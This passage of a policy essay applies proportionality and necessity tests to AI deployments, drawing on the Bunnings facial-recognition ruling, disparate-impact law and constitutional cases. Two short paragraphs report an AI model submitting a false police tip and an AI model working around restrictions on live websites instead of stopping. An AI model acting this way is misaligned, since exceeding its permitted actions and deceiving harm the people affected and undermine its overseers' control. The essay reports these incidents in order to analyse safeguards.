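The narrower aim also changed what the evidence had to show. Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance* reports that Bunnings' security manager conceded that people who were not in the database committed the "vast majority" of incidents, and that the system failed when someone covered their face. Panichi's account of the hearing, *Lowest prices were just the beginning* (2026), adds that a Bunnings witness saw no visible decline in incidents as a result of the trial. That is hard to reconcile with Bunnings' November 2024 statement, which claimed "a clear reduction of incidents" compared with stores without the system.

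These concessions are very damaging if the aim was to reduce all retail crime, but much less so if it was to deal with known offenders. The Tribunal found that the system helped staff deal with known offenders, because staff who could remove one early faced less violence than staff who stepped in after a theft or a threat.

#### Was the narrower aim fair?

A shop may reasonably tackle one part of its crime problem, just as a hospital may open a clinic for one disease. If a measure had to solve the whole problem, nearly every useful measure would fail. Bunnings also banned some people from its stores, and a shop that bans people has a reason to recognise them, whatever technology it uses.

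Known offenders also seem to have caused much of the harm. Bunnings calculated that the top 10% of offenders caused at least 66% of its losses from theft. But this figure supports the company's case less than it seems to, because it excludes violence and does not show how many of those offenders were in the database.

The weak point in the Tribunal's reasoning is the phrase "in the way that FRT did". No other measure identifies people in the way that face matching does, so an aim defined like this comes close to naming the technology. Staff and customers need fewer thefts and assaults by known offenders, and identifying those offenders is only a means to that end. A court order that keeps someone away, or an extra guard in the worst stores, might prevent as many repeat offences without recognising anyone's face. Dowdle's *Facial recognition and privacy law in Australia* reports that the Tribunal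 did consider guards and cameras and found them less effective. But it would be better to compare the measures by the number of repeat offences they prevent than by the number of faces they recognise.

#### What Bunnings believed

Bunnings also won because the statutory exception requires only that the organisation *reasonably believe* the collection of data is necessary, not that it actually be necessary. According to Dowdle, the Tribunal thought the Commissioner had put too much emphasis on whether face matching was objectively necessary. The law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* explains that the Tribunal had to decide only whether Bunnings could reasonably have held its view, rather than whose view was more persuasive.

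The organisation must be able to show that the facts would lead a reasonable person to the same belief, so sincerity alone is not enough. The parties also disputed the meaning of "necessary". The Commissioner took it to mean essential, while the Tribunal accepted a weaker meaning, that the collection must be more than helpful or convenient but need not be indispensable.

Bunnings might not have won with only one of these two advantages. If the Tribunal had kept the Commissioner's broad aim and asked only about reasonable belief, Bunnings would have had to argue that a reasonable company could think it necessary to scan every customer to fight retail crime in general. Its own security manager said that most incidents involved people the system could not recognise, so this would have been difficult to argue, though perhaps not hopeless.

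If the Tribunal had accepted the narrow aim but required objective necessity, Bunnings would probably still have won. The Tribunal had already found that less intrusive alternatives "could not achieve the same outcome" with repeat offenders. The aim therefore seems to have mattered more than the standard of necessity.

LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* attributes the reversal to different findings of fact and notes that the Tribunal affirmed the Commissioner's framework. The Commissioner and the Tribunal did both examine suitability, alternatives and proportionality. But Bunnings' problem could truthfully be described as either retail crime or repeat offenders, so the choice between those descriptions is not really a question of fact.

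Anyone who writes a similar rule for AI can decide separately how narrow an aim may be and whether a reasonable belief is enough. A reasonable belief standard defers to the company under review. This makes sense when the company has to act on incomplete evidence and a mistake would do little harm. It is much riskier for a system that could injure many people, because the company could pass the test with a defensible belief that turns out to be wrong.

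#### What Bunnings lost

The Tribunal upheld the rest of the Commissioner's findings, including that holding data for a few milliseconds counts as collecting it. Some entrance signs mentioned only video surveillance. Later ones said that it "may include facial recognition", but not that the system was in use or why. The privacy policy did not mention face matching. Bunnings argued that telling customers about the system would have tipped off criminals, but the Tribunal thought that a warning might well deter them.

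The Tribunal also held that Bunnings should have carried out a formal, structured and documented risk assessment in advance. According to Holding Redlich's *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026), it regarded what the company had done instead as little more than random enquiries and actions. Bunnings still won on substance, because the Tribunal accepted its belief that nothing milder would work, but it lost on procedure. A company can turn out to be right without having written down its aim and its alternatives, but it takes a risk by not doing so.

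#### Reactions to the ruling

Kind did not appeal, and in a statement the OAIC published in March 2026 told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". In the guide it revised in July, the OAIC addresses narrow aims indirectly, advising that a system effective against only "a narrower subset" of the offending might be disproportionate because its benefits are limited. A company may therefore choose a narrow aim, but it can then claim only a narrow benefit at the balancing stage.

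The Tribunal was less strict about this. It weighed the loss of privacy against "a safer environment for staff and customers". That sounds like the benefit of a much broader aim, although removing violent offenders does make a store safer.

Vladimirova objects in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the decision makes the collection of biometric data depend on the collector's needs and beliefs, and not at all on the choice of the people affected. The criticism is sound, but it applies more to the statute than to the Tribunal, which had to follow the statute's words "reasonably believes".

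Panichi raises the possibility that Bunnings also aimed to spend less on staff, though he offers no direct evidence for this. If a company mainly wants to save money, a reviewer should ask how much it would save and whether that justifies scanning every customer, even if the company cites only safety.

Bunnings plans to bring the technology back within 12 to 18 months, according to The Nightly's *ARA warns on retail crime as Bunnings prepares for rollout*. The pending Kmart review, which concerns refund fraud, may show whether a narrow aim also works for a company with a less violent problem.

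### Three rules for stating an aim

Bunnings had a concrete problem, with incidents that could at least be counted. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models may have vaguer aims. One might want to offer the most capable model on the market, and another might want to keep its market share. Both aims are lawful, but each company has to state its aim so that a reviewer can compare alternatives. Three rules help with this.

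#### Name the outcome, not the tool

A well-stated aim makes sense to someone who has never heard of the technology and lets that person suggest another way to achieve it. "Prevent assaults by people we have banned" meets this standard, while "Recognise the faces of people we have banned" does not. The OAIC similarly warns that a company cannot establish necessity merely by showing that the technology is available, convenient, affordable or desirable.

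The company should state its aim as what people will be able to do with the model, such as checking long contracts for errors. It could then consider a smaller model, or a release restricted to law firms, as an alternative. The aim should not be "offer the most capable model", since by definition no other model can achieve it.

A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and nobody can list them all, but the company can state an aim for each of the main ones. The OAIC similarly advises retailers with many premises that they may need separate assessments where the purpose or the danger differs. If the company also wants people to discover new uses, it can state that as a separate aim, and a reviewer can ask whether a smaller group of users would discover most of them.

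Keeping market share passes this rule because it is an outcome that a company can achieve in many ways, including lower prices, better customer support and a more reliable service. A company that gives this as its reason for a risky release would have to show that none of the safer ways would keep its customers. It would have another problem at the balancing stage, because its market share benefits the company and its investors, while other people may bear the risk.

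Experiments are an exception to the rule. Utah's pilot was partly meant to find out whether an AI can renew prescriptions safely, which requires using one. In such cases the aim should state what the experiment has to establish, so that a reviewer can ask whether fewer patients or closer supervision would be enough. New Zealand's privacy code for biometrics allows a limited trial before the necessity requirement applies, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*. A rule like this needs strict limits on size and duration, or it could cover deployments such as Bunnings' three years of face matching in 63 stores, which the company still describes as a trial.

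#### Fix the aim before choosing the system

A company that has already bought a system can redefine its aim to fit whatever the system does. In the Bunnings case, "known offenders" matched the contents of the database exactly. That may have been the company's aim from the start, but a dated assessment would have made this much easier to check.

AI developers often train a general model first and look for uses later. They can still state an aim before deciding who gets access and with which safeguards. This is late, but it leaves them free to choose between a restricted and a general release. If the aim changes afterwards, the company should record why and look for alternatives again, as Murray proposes for public bodies.

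The aim "offer the most capable model" sets a standard that can't be fixed in advance, because it rises whenever a competitor releases something better. A model could meet the aim one day and fail the next, even though it is just as useful to customers. The company could instead name the tasks the model has to perform and the date by which customers need it.

The company that wants to keep its market share can write down a figure before it has a model to release. It should also write down which customers it expects to lose and why. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that those customers would have left because they wanted exactly the features its new model has.

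#### Give the level of success needed

If the aim doesn't specify what level of performance is sufficient, the company can reject any alternative that performs even slightly worse than the AI. Doctronic, for example, could state that nine out of ten patients should have an answer within an hour. If physicians can approve prescription renewals that quickly, Doctronic can't reject that option just because an AI takes two minutes.

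Including a target level in the aim also lets reviewers judge whether the chosen system has failed. At the Bunnings hearing, the Commissioner's barrister suggested that the system had produced 16 false matches and no correct ones in one two-month period, according to Panichi. Bunnings replied that staff used discretion when reviewing alerts. If Bunnings had set a target, such as halving the number of assaults by banned people, the Tribunal could have judged how much such a period mattered.

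If the stated aim is to release the "most capable" model, any less capable alternative is disqualified. For the contract-checking model, the company could instead find out what lawyers need, for example that the model catches 95 out of 100 serious errors. If last year's model already does that, the company has to give another reason for releasing the new one, such as a lower price or the ability to check a harder type of contract.

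A company that states its aim as a market share should explain how it chose the figure. If the company needs enough customers to cover the cost of running the service, a reviewer can check that against the accounts. An aim of "at least 25% of the market" is harder to justify, because if five companies each adopt it, at least one will fail, however capable its model is.

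## Listing the alternatives

Once a company has stated its aim, it has to list the other ways of achieving it. Most mistakes at this stage are omissions. A reviewer can criticize the options listed, but may never think of one the company left out.

### What counts as available

Bilchitz distinguishes three senses in which an alternative can be possible. Logical possibility is the widest and includes people flying without aircraft. Physical possibility includes cable cars that carry commuters above a whole city, which engineers could build at absurd expense. Practical feasibility depends on money, time and skills. For Doctronic, a chatbot that never makes a mistake is logically possible, and a doctor who visits every patient at home before each renewal is physically possible. A doctor who approves each renewal from an office is practically feasible, because Doctronic has done it.

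If reviewers count every alternative that is logically or physically possible, no deployment can pass, since anyone can imagine something safer. Counting only practically feasible alternatives can make the test too easy to pass. Bilchitz warns that a government can call an alternative unaffordable when it costs only slightly more, or politically impossible when the majority dislikes accommodating a minority. A company can likewise say that it has no budget or that its customers would complain.

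In *S v Williams* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court considered whether whipping young offenders was constitutional. The state argued that the country lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The court agreed that it had to consider which punishments were available in practice, not just on paper, but it also held that the state should provide resources to uphold constitutional values. It discussed alternatives such as community service and found whipping unconstitutional.

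Bilchitz concludes that both sides should put forward their leading alternatives and that judges should examine any claim that an alternative is unfeasible. A company that rejects physician approval as impractical should therefore say how many physicians it would need, what they would cost and how long it would take to hire them, so that a reviewer can check the figures.

#### Cost

The Israeli judge Aharon Barak, whose view Bilchitz criticises, would exclude any alternative that costs more than the measure under review and consider such alternatives only at the balancing stage. That would leave most lists of alternatives nearly empty, because safer options usually cost more.

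American discrimination law has never settled how much more an alternative can cost before a firm may reject it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) finds that courts have rejected alternatives with high costs, especially if the benefit was doubtful. But an appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that an employer cannot justify a discriminatory practice by the administrative expense it avoids. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more.

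The 2023 position suits AI better, particularly with a refinement from Black and colleagues, who would expect firms to spend more when the harm is more severe. Who pays also matters. Suppose physician approval adds $3 to a $5 renewal. If the company can absorb the $3, it loses some profit and the option is available. If it has to raise its price and a third of its patients stop renewing, patients bear the loss and approval serves the aim less well.

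#### Delay and options that nobody has built

A well-stated aim includes a date, which helps a company decide whether a slower option is still an alternative. Waiting two months for a safer version of a shopping assistant hurts almost nobody, but the same wait for a prescribing system could harm patients who have no other way to get a prescription. Companies should also consider starting with the safest part of a service and adding the rest later.

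Options that don't exist yet are harder to deal with. Black and colleagues report that under American discrimination law an alternative must not be hypothetical or speculative. This protects defendants from claims based on imagined alternatives, but it also gives developers control over the list, because they can keep a safer version off it by not building one. Black and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what a firm could have discovered with reasonable effort.

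An unbuilt option should count if competent engineers could build it with known methods by the date set in the aim, and if some evidence suggests it would work, such as a small trial or a similar product elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that asks for confirmation before it sends money would easily qualify, but a large model that provably never deceives anyone would not.

### Eight kinds of alternative to a capable AI system

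A company can use the following kinds of alternatives as a checklist. It should also consider combining them, since two modest restrictions may work better than one severe one.

#### Replacing the system

The company can achieve its aim without AI, often by ordinary means such as the badges and registers that data protection authorities prefer. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, set out four options for the police in a crowded place such as a station: do nothing, send officers, have people watch the cameras live, or add face recognition. The list usefully separates doing without AI from doing nothing. The main weakness of the ordinary methods is scale, because no officer can compare thousands of passing faces with a watchlist. The list omits options between human observers and full live recognition. For example, the police could run the software at a single entrance for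 two hours, or only after a crime, on recorded footage.

A simpler or narrower model is another option. A lender can use logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant, instead of a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) tested both on two public datasets. The random forest made the most useful predictions but produced the widest gap in selection rates between two groups. Simpler models are often less accurate, and narrow ones tend to fail on cases their designers did not expect.

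If the job requires a general-purpose model, the company can use a less capable one, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Such models do worse on difficult tasks and are not always safer. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. A company should therefore test a weaker model before listing it as the lower-risk alternative.

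#### Limiting what the system does

An AI can advise a person instead of acting on its own, as Doctronic's AI did while physicians approved its prescription renewals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go much further, proposing a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. Scientist AI could also estimate how likely a separate AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

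Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a more limited argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They think the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They distinguish several levels of autonomy, from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs its own code without human limits, and oppose building the last.

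The usual reply is that users want agents to act. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because people are slow. This is a good point about programming, for example, where users would lose much of the benefit if they had to approve every command. But it doesn't justify autonomy for every action, since a coding agent can work freely on a copy of the software and ask before it changes the live version. Bengio's proposal is a weaker candidate for most companies' lists, because a deployer can choose it only if a version exists that can do the task.

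Another weakness of advice is that people may approve it without reading it. A physician who approves hundreds of renewals an hour, for example, adds little safety.

The company can also give the system fewer tools or cut off its internet access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response. The incidents suggest that a company should remove a dangerous tool rather than rely on instructions not to use it. An offline evaluation may reveal less about how a model behaves online, but Anthropic could evidently do without live access for a time, so this option was probably available earlier for at least some of its tests.

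#### Limiting who gets it and when

A developer can limit access to a model to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer then decides who benefits, and small organisations without connections may have to wait.

A developer can also host the model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model independently. OpenAI hosts its most capable models but published the weights of a smaller family, gpt-oss, in August 2025. A developer can monitor a hosted model, filter its output and withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Hosting is a poor alternative for users that can't send their data to an outside company, such as hospitals with confidential letters.

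Finally, the developer can wait, as OpenAI did when it paused training its most capable models. Delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time, so the list should include what the developer would test or repair before release. Competitors may also release similar models in the meantime, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

### The search for less discriminatory algorithms

A checklist doesn't tell a company how hard to search within each kind of alternative. Lenders and employers in the United States have faced this question under the doctrine of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court introduced in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Under this doctrine, a policy can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A case has three steps:

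1. The plaintiff shows that the policy disadvantages the group, for example because a lender's model approves fewer Black applicants.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves this need with less disparity.

The last step of a disparate impact analysis applies a necessity test to private companies. If the challenged policy is a predictive model, the alternative may be a "less discriminatory algorithm", another model that predicts as well but treats groups less unequally.

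#### Why equally accurate models can differ

Suppose that 50 men and 50 women apply for a loan, and that 30 people in each group would repay it. Model A wrongly rejects ten women who would repay and wrongly approves ten men who would not, so it approves 40 men and 20 women. Model B also makes ten mistakes of each type but divides them equally between the groups, so it approves 30 men and 30 women. Both models are right about 80 of the 100 applicants and approve ten bad loans, so the lender loses nothing by choosing Model B.

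Training involves chance, such as which examples a model sees and in what order, so repeating it can produce a model that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

The groups may also differ in how many people would repay. Suppose 30 men would repay but only 20 women would. A perfect model would approve 30 men and 20 women, and no model could close that gap without making mistakes. Laufer and colleagues calculate when such a difference justifies a gap. They define a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with the second share weighted by how much a bad loan matters. If the weight is one, a perfect model scores 1. The best decisions with equal approval rates reject ten of the men who would repay. They approve 40 of the 50 good borrowers and none of the bad ones, for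 a score of 0.8.

A real lender might approve 45 of the 50 good borrowers and 10 of the 50 bad ones, which gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. That lender can't claim that the gap is unavoidable, because a set of decisions with no gap would be at least as useful. Laufer and colleagues conclude that this claim holds only for models that are already extremely accurate. Their proof assumes that somebody knows who will repay, so it shows that better decisions exist but doesn't guarantee that a lender could find them.

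#### What the searches found

Laufer and colleagues also tried a very simple search. They trained 10,000 versions of each model. They then drew up to 100 at random, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and checked it on new data, repeating this process 2,000 times. The table compares the version chosen from 100 with the average version, using a dataset on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Changes are in percentage points.

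| Model and method of variation | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | How often the chosen version really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new training samples | −4.5 | −1.1 (not statistically significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new training samples | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, new training samples | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

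The random forest became slightly fairer and slightly more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no statistically significant improvement. Equally good alternatives therefore exist in practice, but retraining alone may not find a much better one.

A broader search did better at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. With Upstart's agreement, an independent monitor examined its model and found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. According to Black and colleagues, the monitor then tried every subset of the model's input data and adjusted the training settings. It found several models with less disparity whose performance was within the original model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably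 inaccurate. The project took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

#### Who has to search

In 2013 the US housing department put the burden of identifying an alternative on the plaintiff, because otherwise the defendant would have to prove a negative. Black and colleagues think the company should search for alternatives before deployment. It has the data, and it already tries out many versions of a model to find an accurate one, so comparing their effects on different groups adds little work. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the expertise to do this.

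The proposal largely answers the department's objection, because the company would have to show only that it had searched reasonably, rather than prove that no alternative exists. It would also have to record why it stopped searching and adopt a suitable alternative if it found one. The plaintiff could still point to a model the company had missed.

#### When the search can stop

Companies object that a search for alternatives could go on forever. This worry has some basis. Laufer and colleagues prove that, even with complete information about the population, deciding whether any less discriminatory model exists at a given level of usefulness is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large problem of this type quickly. But they also show that a company with the same information can efficiently get very close to the best answer. The difficulty therefore matters only if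 the law requires the very best model. If an alternative has to be better by a meaningful margin, as Justice Goldberg proposed for Israeli constitutional law, a company that has come close enough to the best answer is safe.

Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when a company can stop training alternative models. The company sets a value on reducing the gap and stops when the improvement it can expect from another model is worth less than the cost of training it. If training costs $100 and the company values a reduction of one percentage point at $10,000, it can stop once the expected improvement falls below 0.01 points. The researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit on that improvement. The limit is correct with high probability, and the company can show it to a court. In their tests on credit and housing data, another model brought almost no improvement after about 60 attempts, and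 in several cases after fewer than ten.

The rule depends on the $10,000 figure, which the company chooses. A company that puts a low value on fairness can stop searching almost immediately, so a reviewer should check that figure before checking the calculation. The rule also covers only the type of variation the company tried, so even after retraining 60 models, it may still be worth trying different input data.

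Laufer and colleagues also warn that someone who already knows the outcomes can nearly always construct a model that looks fairer and more accurate on past data, for example by memorising the right answers. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably *project* to be at least as accurate and significantly less unequal. The same caution applies to a critic who, after an accident, proposes a safeguard that would have prevented it.

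#### The present position in the United States

Federal agencies have largely abandoned the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to make enforcing it a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed it from the main regulation on credit discrimination, and in October 2026 civil rights groups sued over the change (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing it (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar change at the health department.

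The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the government's guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the department thinks that any alternative must be equally effective and that an employer need only show that its practice is rational, convenient or helpful. Even the Australian tribunal that ruled for Bunnings required more than convenience. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency responsible for the guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them.

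The Civil Rights Act still contains the doctrine, which Congress wrote into it for employment in 1991. Burrows (2026), a former head of that agency, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act covers AI hiring tools. So a rejected applicant may still sue an employer over its search for alternatives, even though a federal agency is unlikely to raise the issue.

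#### Using the precedent for other AI systems

A lender can retrain a small credit model 60 times at little cost. No developer can do this with a large general-purpose model, but many of the settings around it are cheap to change, including its instructions, filters, access to tools and when it refers a case to a person. For example, Doctronic could test dozens of referral rules on past cases and count the errors under each.

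The precedent is less useful for rare disasters. A lender can measure the gap in approval rates for every candidate model before deploying one, but a developer can't count the attacks on hospitals that each version of a release would make possible. The developer therefore has no comparable measure for judging when further searching is pointless.

### How lists go wrong

A company that has already chosen its system may list only alternatives that nobody would want, such as closing the service or hiring a thousand clerks. It may also list a good alternative but give it a poor trial, for example by comparing a large model that its engineers tuned for six months with a small one that they tried for an afternoon. A reviewer can ask how much time and money the company spent improving each option. The reviewer can also check the list against what patients, staff or critics proposed and what similar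 organisations already use. If physicians approve renewals at a competing service and the list does not include physician approval, the company should explain why.

Developers also tend to list only their own products as alternatives, which might be the new model, last year's model and the new model with a stricter filter. A hospital that copies this list will leave out rival products and options that don't use AI, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. A reviewer should look for at least one option that would earn the developer nothing. A developer does not have to offer its competitors' models, but the safeguards on those models can show what is feasible.

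A list can also be too long. A company that lists several nearly identical rates of physician checks has explored only one idea. Hays and colleagues similarly point out that if a firm trains a million models when a hundred would have been nearly as good, a regulator might decide that it put its effort in the wrong place.

A reviewer comparing the alternatives should ignore money that has already been spent. Suppose a hospital has paid £2 million for an AI system that decides how urgently patients need to be seen, and then learns that a nurse-led telephone service would be safer. The £2 million is gone whichever option the hospital chooses. Black and colleagues would forbid companies to rely on such costs. A penalty for cancelling the contract is different, because the hospital would pay it only if it switched. But if the hospital signed the contract before it looked for alternatives and the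 reviewer counted the penalty, the hospital would benefit from having skipped the search. The reviewer should compare the options as they stood when the hospital fixed its aim, and can check the dates of the contract and the assessment to see which came first. The reviewer should still count any harm to patients from a sudden change, because they did not sign the contract.

Reviewers can make lists worse by penalizing companies for including options they rejected. Black and colleagues say that a rejected model might serve as evidence that the company knew of a fairer option. That is reasonable if the company's own tests showed that the model was fairer and just as good. But in experiments by Laufer and colleagues, the random forest search usually did not select the version that turned out to have the smallest gap, simply because the test data was imperfect. If a company can lose a case over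 any rejected option it recorded, its lawyers will advise it to record fewer. A reviewer should therefore judge a rejection by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

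## Judging whether an alternative is effective enough

Once the list of alternatives is complete, a reviewer has to remove the ones that don't achieve the aim. The condition of equal effectiveness does this, but if an alternative must work exactly as well as the measure under review, any small shortfall rules it out, as with the smaller training dataset and the call centre. The reviewer then always has to choose the most capable system.

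Bilchitz presents this as the objection that the strict version is too weak. The opposite objection is that it is too strong, because judges can always imagine a milder measure. Both objections are fair. Under the strict version, a measure fails if an equally effective alternative is even slightly less harmful, but it survives if every less harmful alternative is even slightly less effective.

### The strict reading and the route of a fence

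The Israeli judge Aharon Barak, who would also exclude any costlier alternative, defends the strict reading. In a passage that Bilchitz quotes, he requires an alternative to fulfil the law's purpose "at the same level of intensity and efficiency". If no alternative does, the measure is necessary and the court moves on to balancing, which Barak considers the most important step.

Barak wrote the leading judgment of this kind, *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), as president of the Supreme Court of Israel. The case concerned about 40 kilometres of the fence that Israel was building in the West Bank to keep out attackers. On one stretch, the military commander wanted the fence to go around a mountain that overlooks the area. This would have cut more than 13,000 farmers off from their land. A group of former senior officers proposed another route, which left the mountain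 outside the fence and did much less harm to the villages. The commander thought it would provide less security.

The judges said they were not military experts and accepted the commander's opinion that the alternative route provided less security. The alternative was therefore not equally effective, so the commander's route passed the necessity test. At the balancing stage, however, the judges compared the two routes again and asked how much security the commander's route added. They called the difference "minute" next to the harm to the farmers and annulled the orders for that stretch.

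The judges rejected the commander's route because a milder one was available, and Bilchitz thinks it should therefore have failed at the necessity stage. The farmers won anyway, so it may seem not to matter at which stage a judge compares the alternatives.

According to *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality* (2020), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gives the legislature the benefit of the doubt about whether an alternative is equally effective, so laws rarely fail for lack of necessity. In 2007 the court considered a law that required people who trim horses' hooves to qualify fully as farriers. The judges thought that theoretical knowledge of a farrier's other techniques would be enough, because a trimmer could send a difficult horse to a farrier. But they could not rule out that the full training had some marginal benefit, so they rejected the requirement at the later balancing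 stage rather than for lack of necessity.

A strict reading therefore does limited damage in a court that takes balancing seriously. It is more dangerous when a company assesses its own deployment, because the company then makes the decisive comparison at the balancing step, where it has the most freedom to choose the weights. Some experimental evidence also supports making the comparison earlier. *Necessity or balancing* found that policy decisions protected rights more when people applied the necessity test than when they applied balancing.

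### Looser readings in Germany and Canada

The German court has not always been so strict. In 1980 it considered a ban on puffed-rice sweets, including Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, that shoppers might mistake for chocolate. It held that requiring labels would protect consumers "in an equally effective but less incisive way" (quoted in Alexy, *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*).

Bilchitz points out that this can't be literally true. If shops can't sell the rabbit, nobody can buy it by mistake, whereas a label helps only people who read it. Alexy approves of the decision and describes necessity as a choice between means that are "broadly speaking, equally suitable". But his argument for the strict version of necessity assumed that the milder measure was no worse for either of the two conflicting principles. If it is only broadly as good, consumers lose a little protection, and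 somebody has to decide that the loss is small enough to ignore.

In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada said explicitly that an alternative may be somewhat less effective than the measure it would replace. The case concerned a religious community whose members believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to have their photographs taken. Alberta had exempted people with such beliefs from the driving licence photo, but ended the exemption in 2003. It wanted every driver's face in a database so that software could detect anyone applying for a licence in another person's name.

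Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not achieve the government's aim to exactly the same degree as the challenged law, as long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner". She warned that an unrealistically precise aim would protect a law from scrutiny at this stage.

The Hutterites still lost. They had proposed a licence without a photo, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". The majority held that this would significantly compromise the aim, because a criminal could take over the identity of someone whose face was not in the database. The Hutterites replied that the risk was low, since few people would ask for an exemption. McLachlin answered that they were still accepting some increase in risk, so this argument did not help them at the necessity stage.

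That answer is hard to reconcile with her own standard, which allows some loss of effectiveness. The exemption had existed for almost 30 years, and a lower court had found no evidence that it had caused harm. In the majority's favour, identity theft had grown enormously over that time, so the past record was not a reliable guide. But the main reason for the outcome was how the majority stated the aim. It accepted that Alberta wanted to *minimise* identity theft involving licences, and only a photo of every driver could reduce the risk as far as possible. When an aim contains a superlative, as in "offer the most capable model", an alternative has to be just as effective to meet it, even if the judge has just rejected that requirement.

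### Bilchitz's moderate version

Bilchitz develops McLachlin's phrase into a complete procedure, which he calls the moderate interpretation of necessity:

1. Identify all feasible alternatives, and say openly what makes an alternative feasible.
2. Determine how well the measure and each alternative achieve the aim. Keep only the alternatives that achieve it in a real and substantial manner.
3. Determine how much the measure and each remaining alternative affect people's rights, accepting that the answer will be approximate.
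4. Compare all of them on both points, and judge whether the measure is the best of the feasible options.

The last step is the biggest change, because a judge who finds an option that is much milder but a little less effective must now decide whether the gain for people's rights makes up for the loss in effectiveness. In the Israeli case, the former officers' route still gave Israelis substantial protection and spared the farmers most of the harm, so Bilchitz concludes that the commander's route was not necessary.

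Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German court, has criticised Canadian judges for this kind of weighing. He thinks they deceive themselves if they make value judgements under a neutral-sounding heading, and that mixing the steps makes results less predictable. McLachlin also wanted to leave balancing until the last step.

Bilchitz replies that the weighing in step 4 is much narrower than balancing, because it only compares measures with the same aim. Balancing means deciding whether achieving the aim is worth the harm at all, which the court in Jena refused to do in the case of the hunter who shot a trespasser.

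That is a good answer to the objection that the two steps are really one. Grimm is still right that the word "substantial" can involve an unstated value judgement, because Bilchitz doesn't say how much loss of effectiveness is too much. Step 4 could also be too demanding, since a measure would fail if another option was only slightly better. Justice Goldberg's requirement that the alternative do *significantly* less harm would prevent this.

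### The frontier of options

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* offers a clearer way to set out the comparison. It grew out of workshops the European Commission's AI Office held on how much testing it may require from developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

The method plots every possible evaluation on a graph. One axis is effectiveness, meaning how much the evaluation reveals about a risk. The other is burden, which includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation reveals at least as much with less burden. The necessary evaluations form a Pareto frontier. Each testing technique appears as a curve, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer samples, or with better or worse tools.

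The worked case concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three methods:

- HonestCyberEval shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to run. A model that fails with so much help is probably not dangerous, but success is only a weak sign of risk.
- BountyBench comes closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems to run it.
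- CyberGym uses the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Each method is on the frontier because it can reach some level of effectiveness more cheaply than the other two. The necessity test therefore eliminates none of them, and the regulator has to choose at the balancing stage. The regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and the more expensive methods only if there are signs of higher risk.

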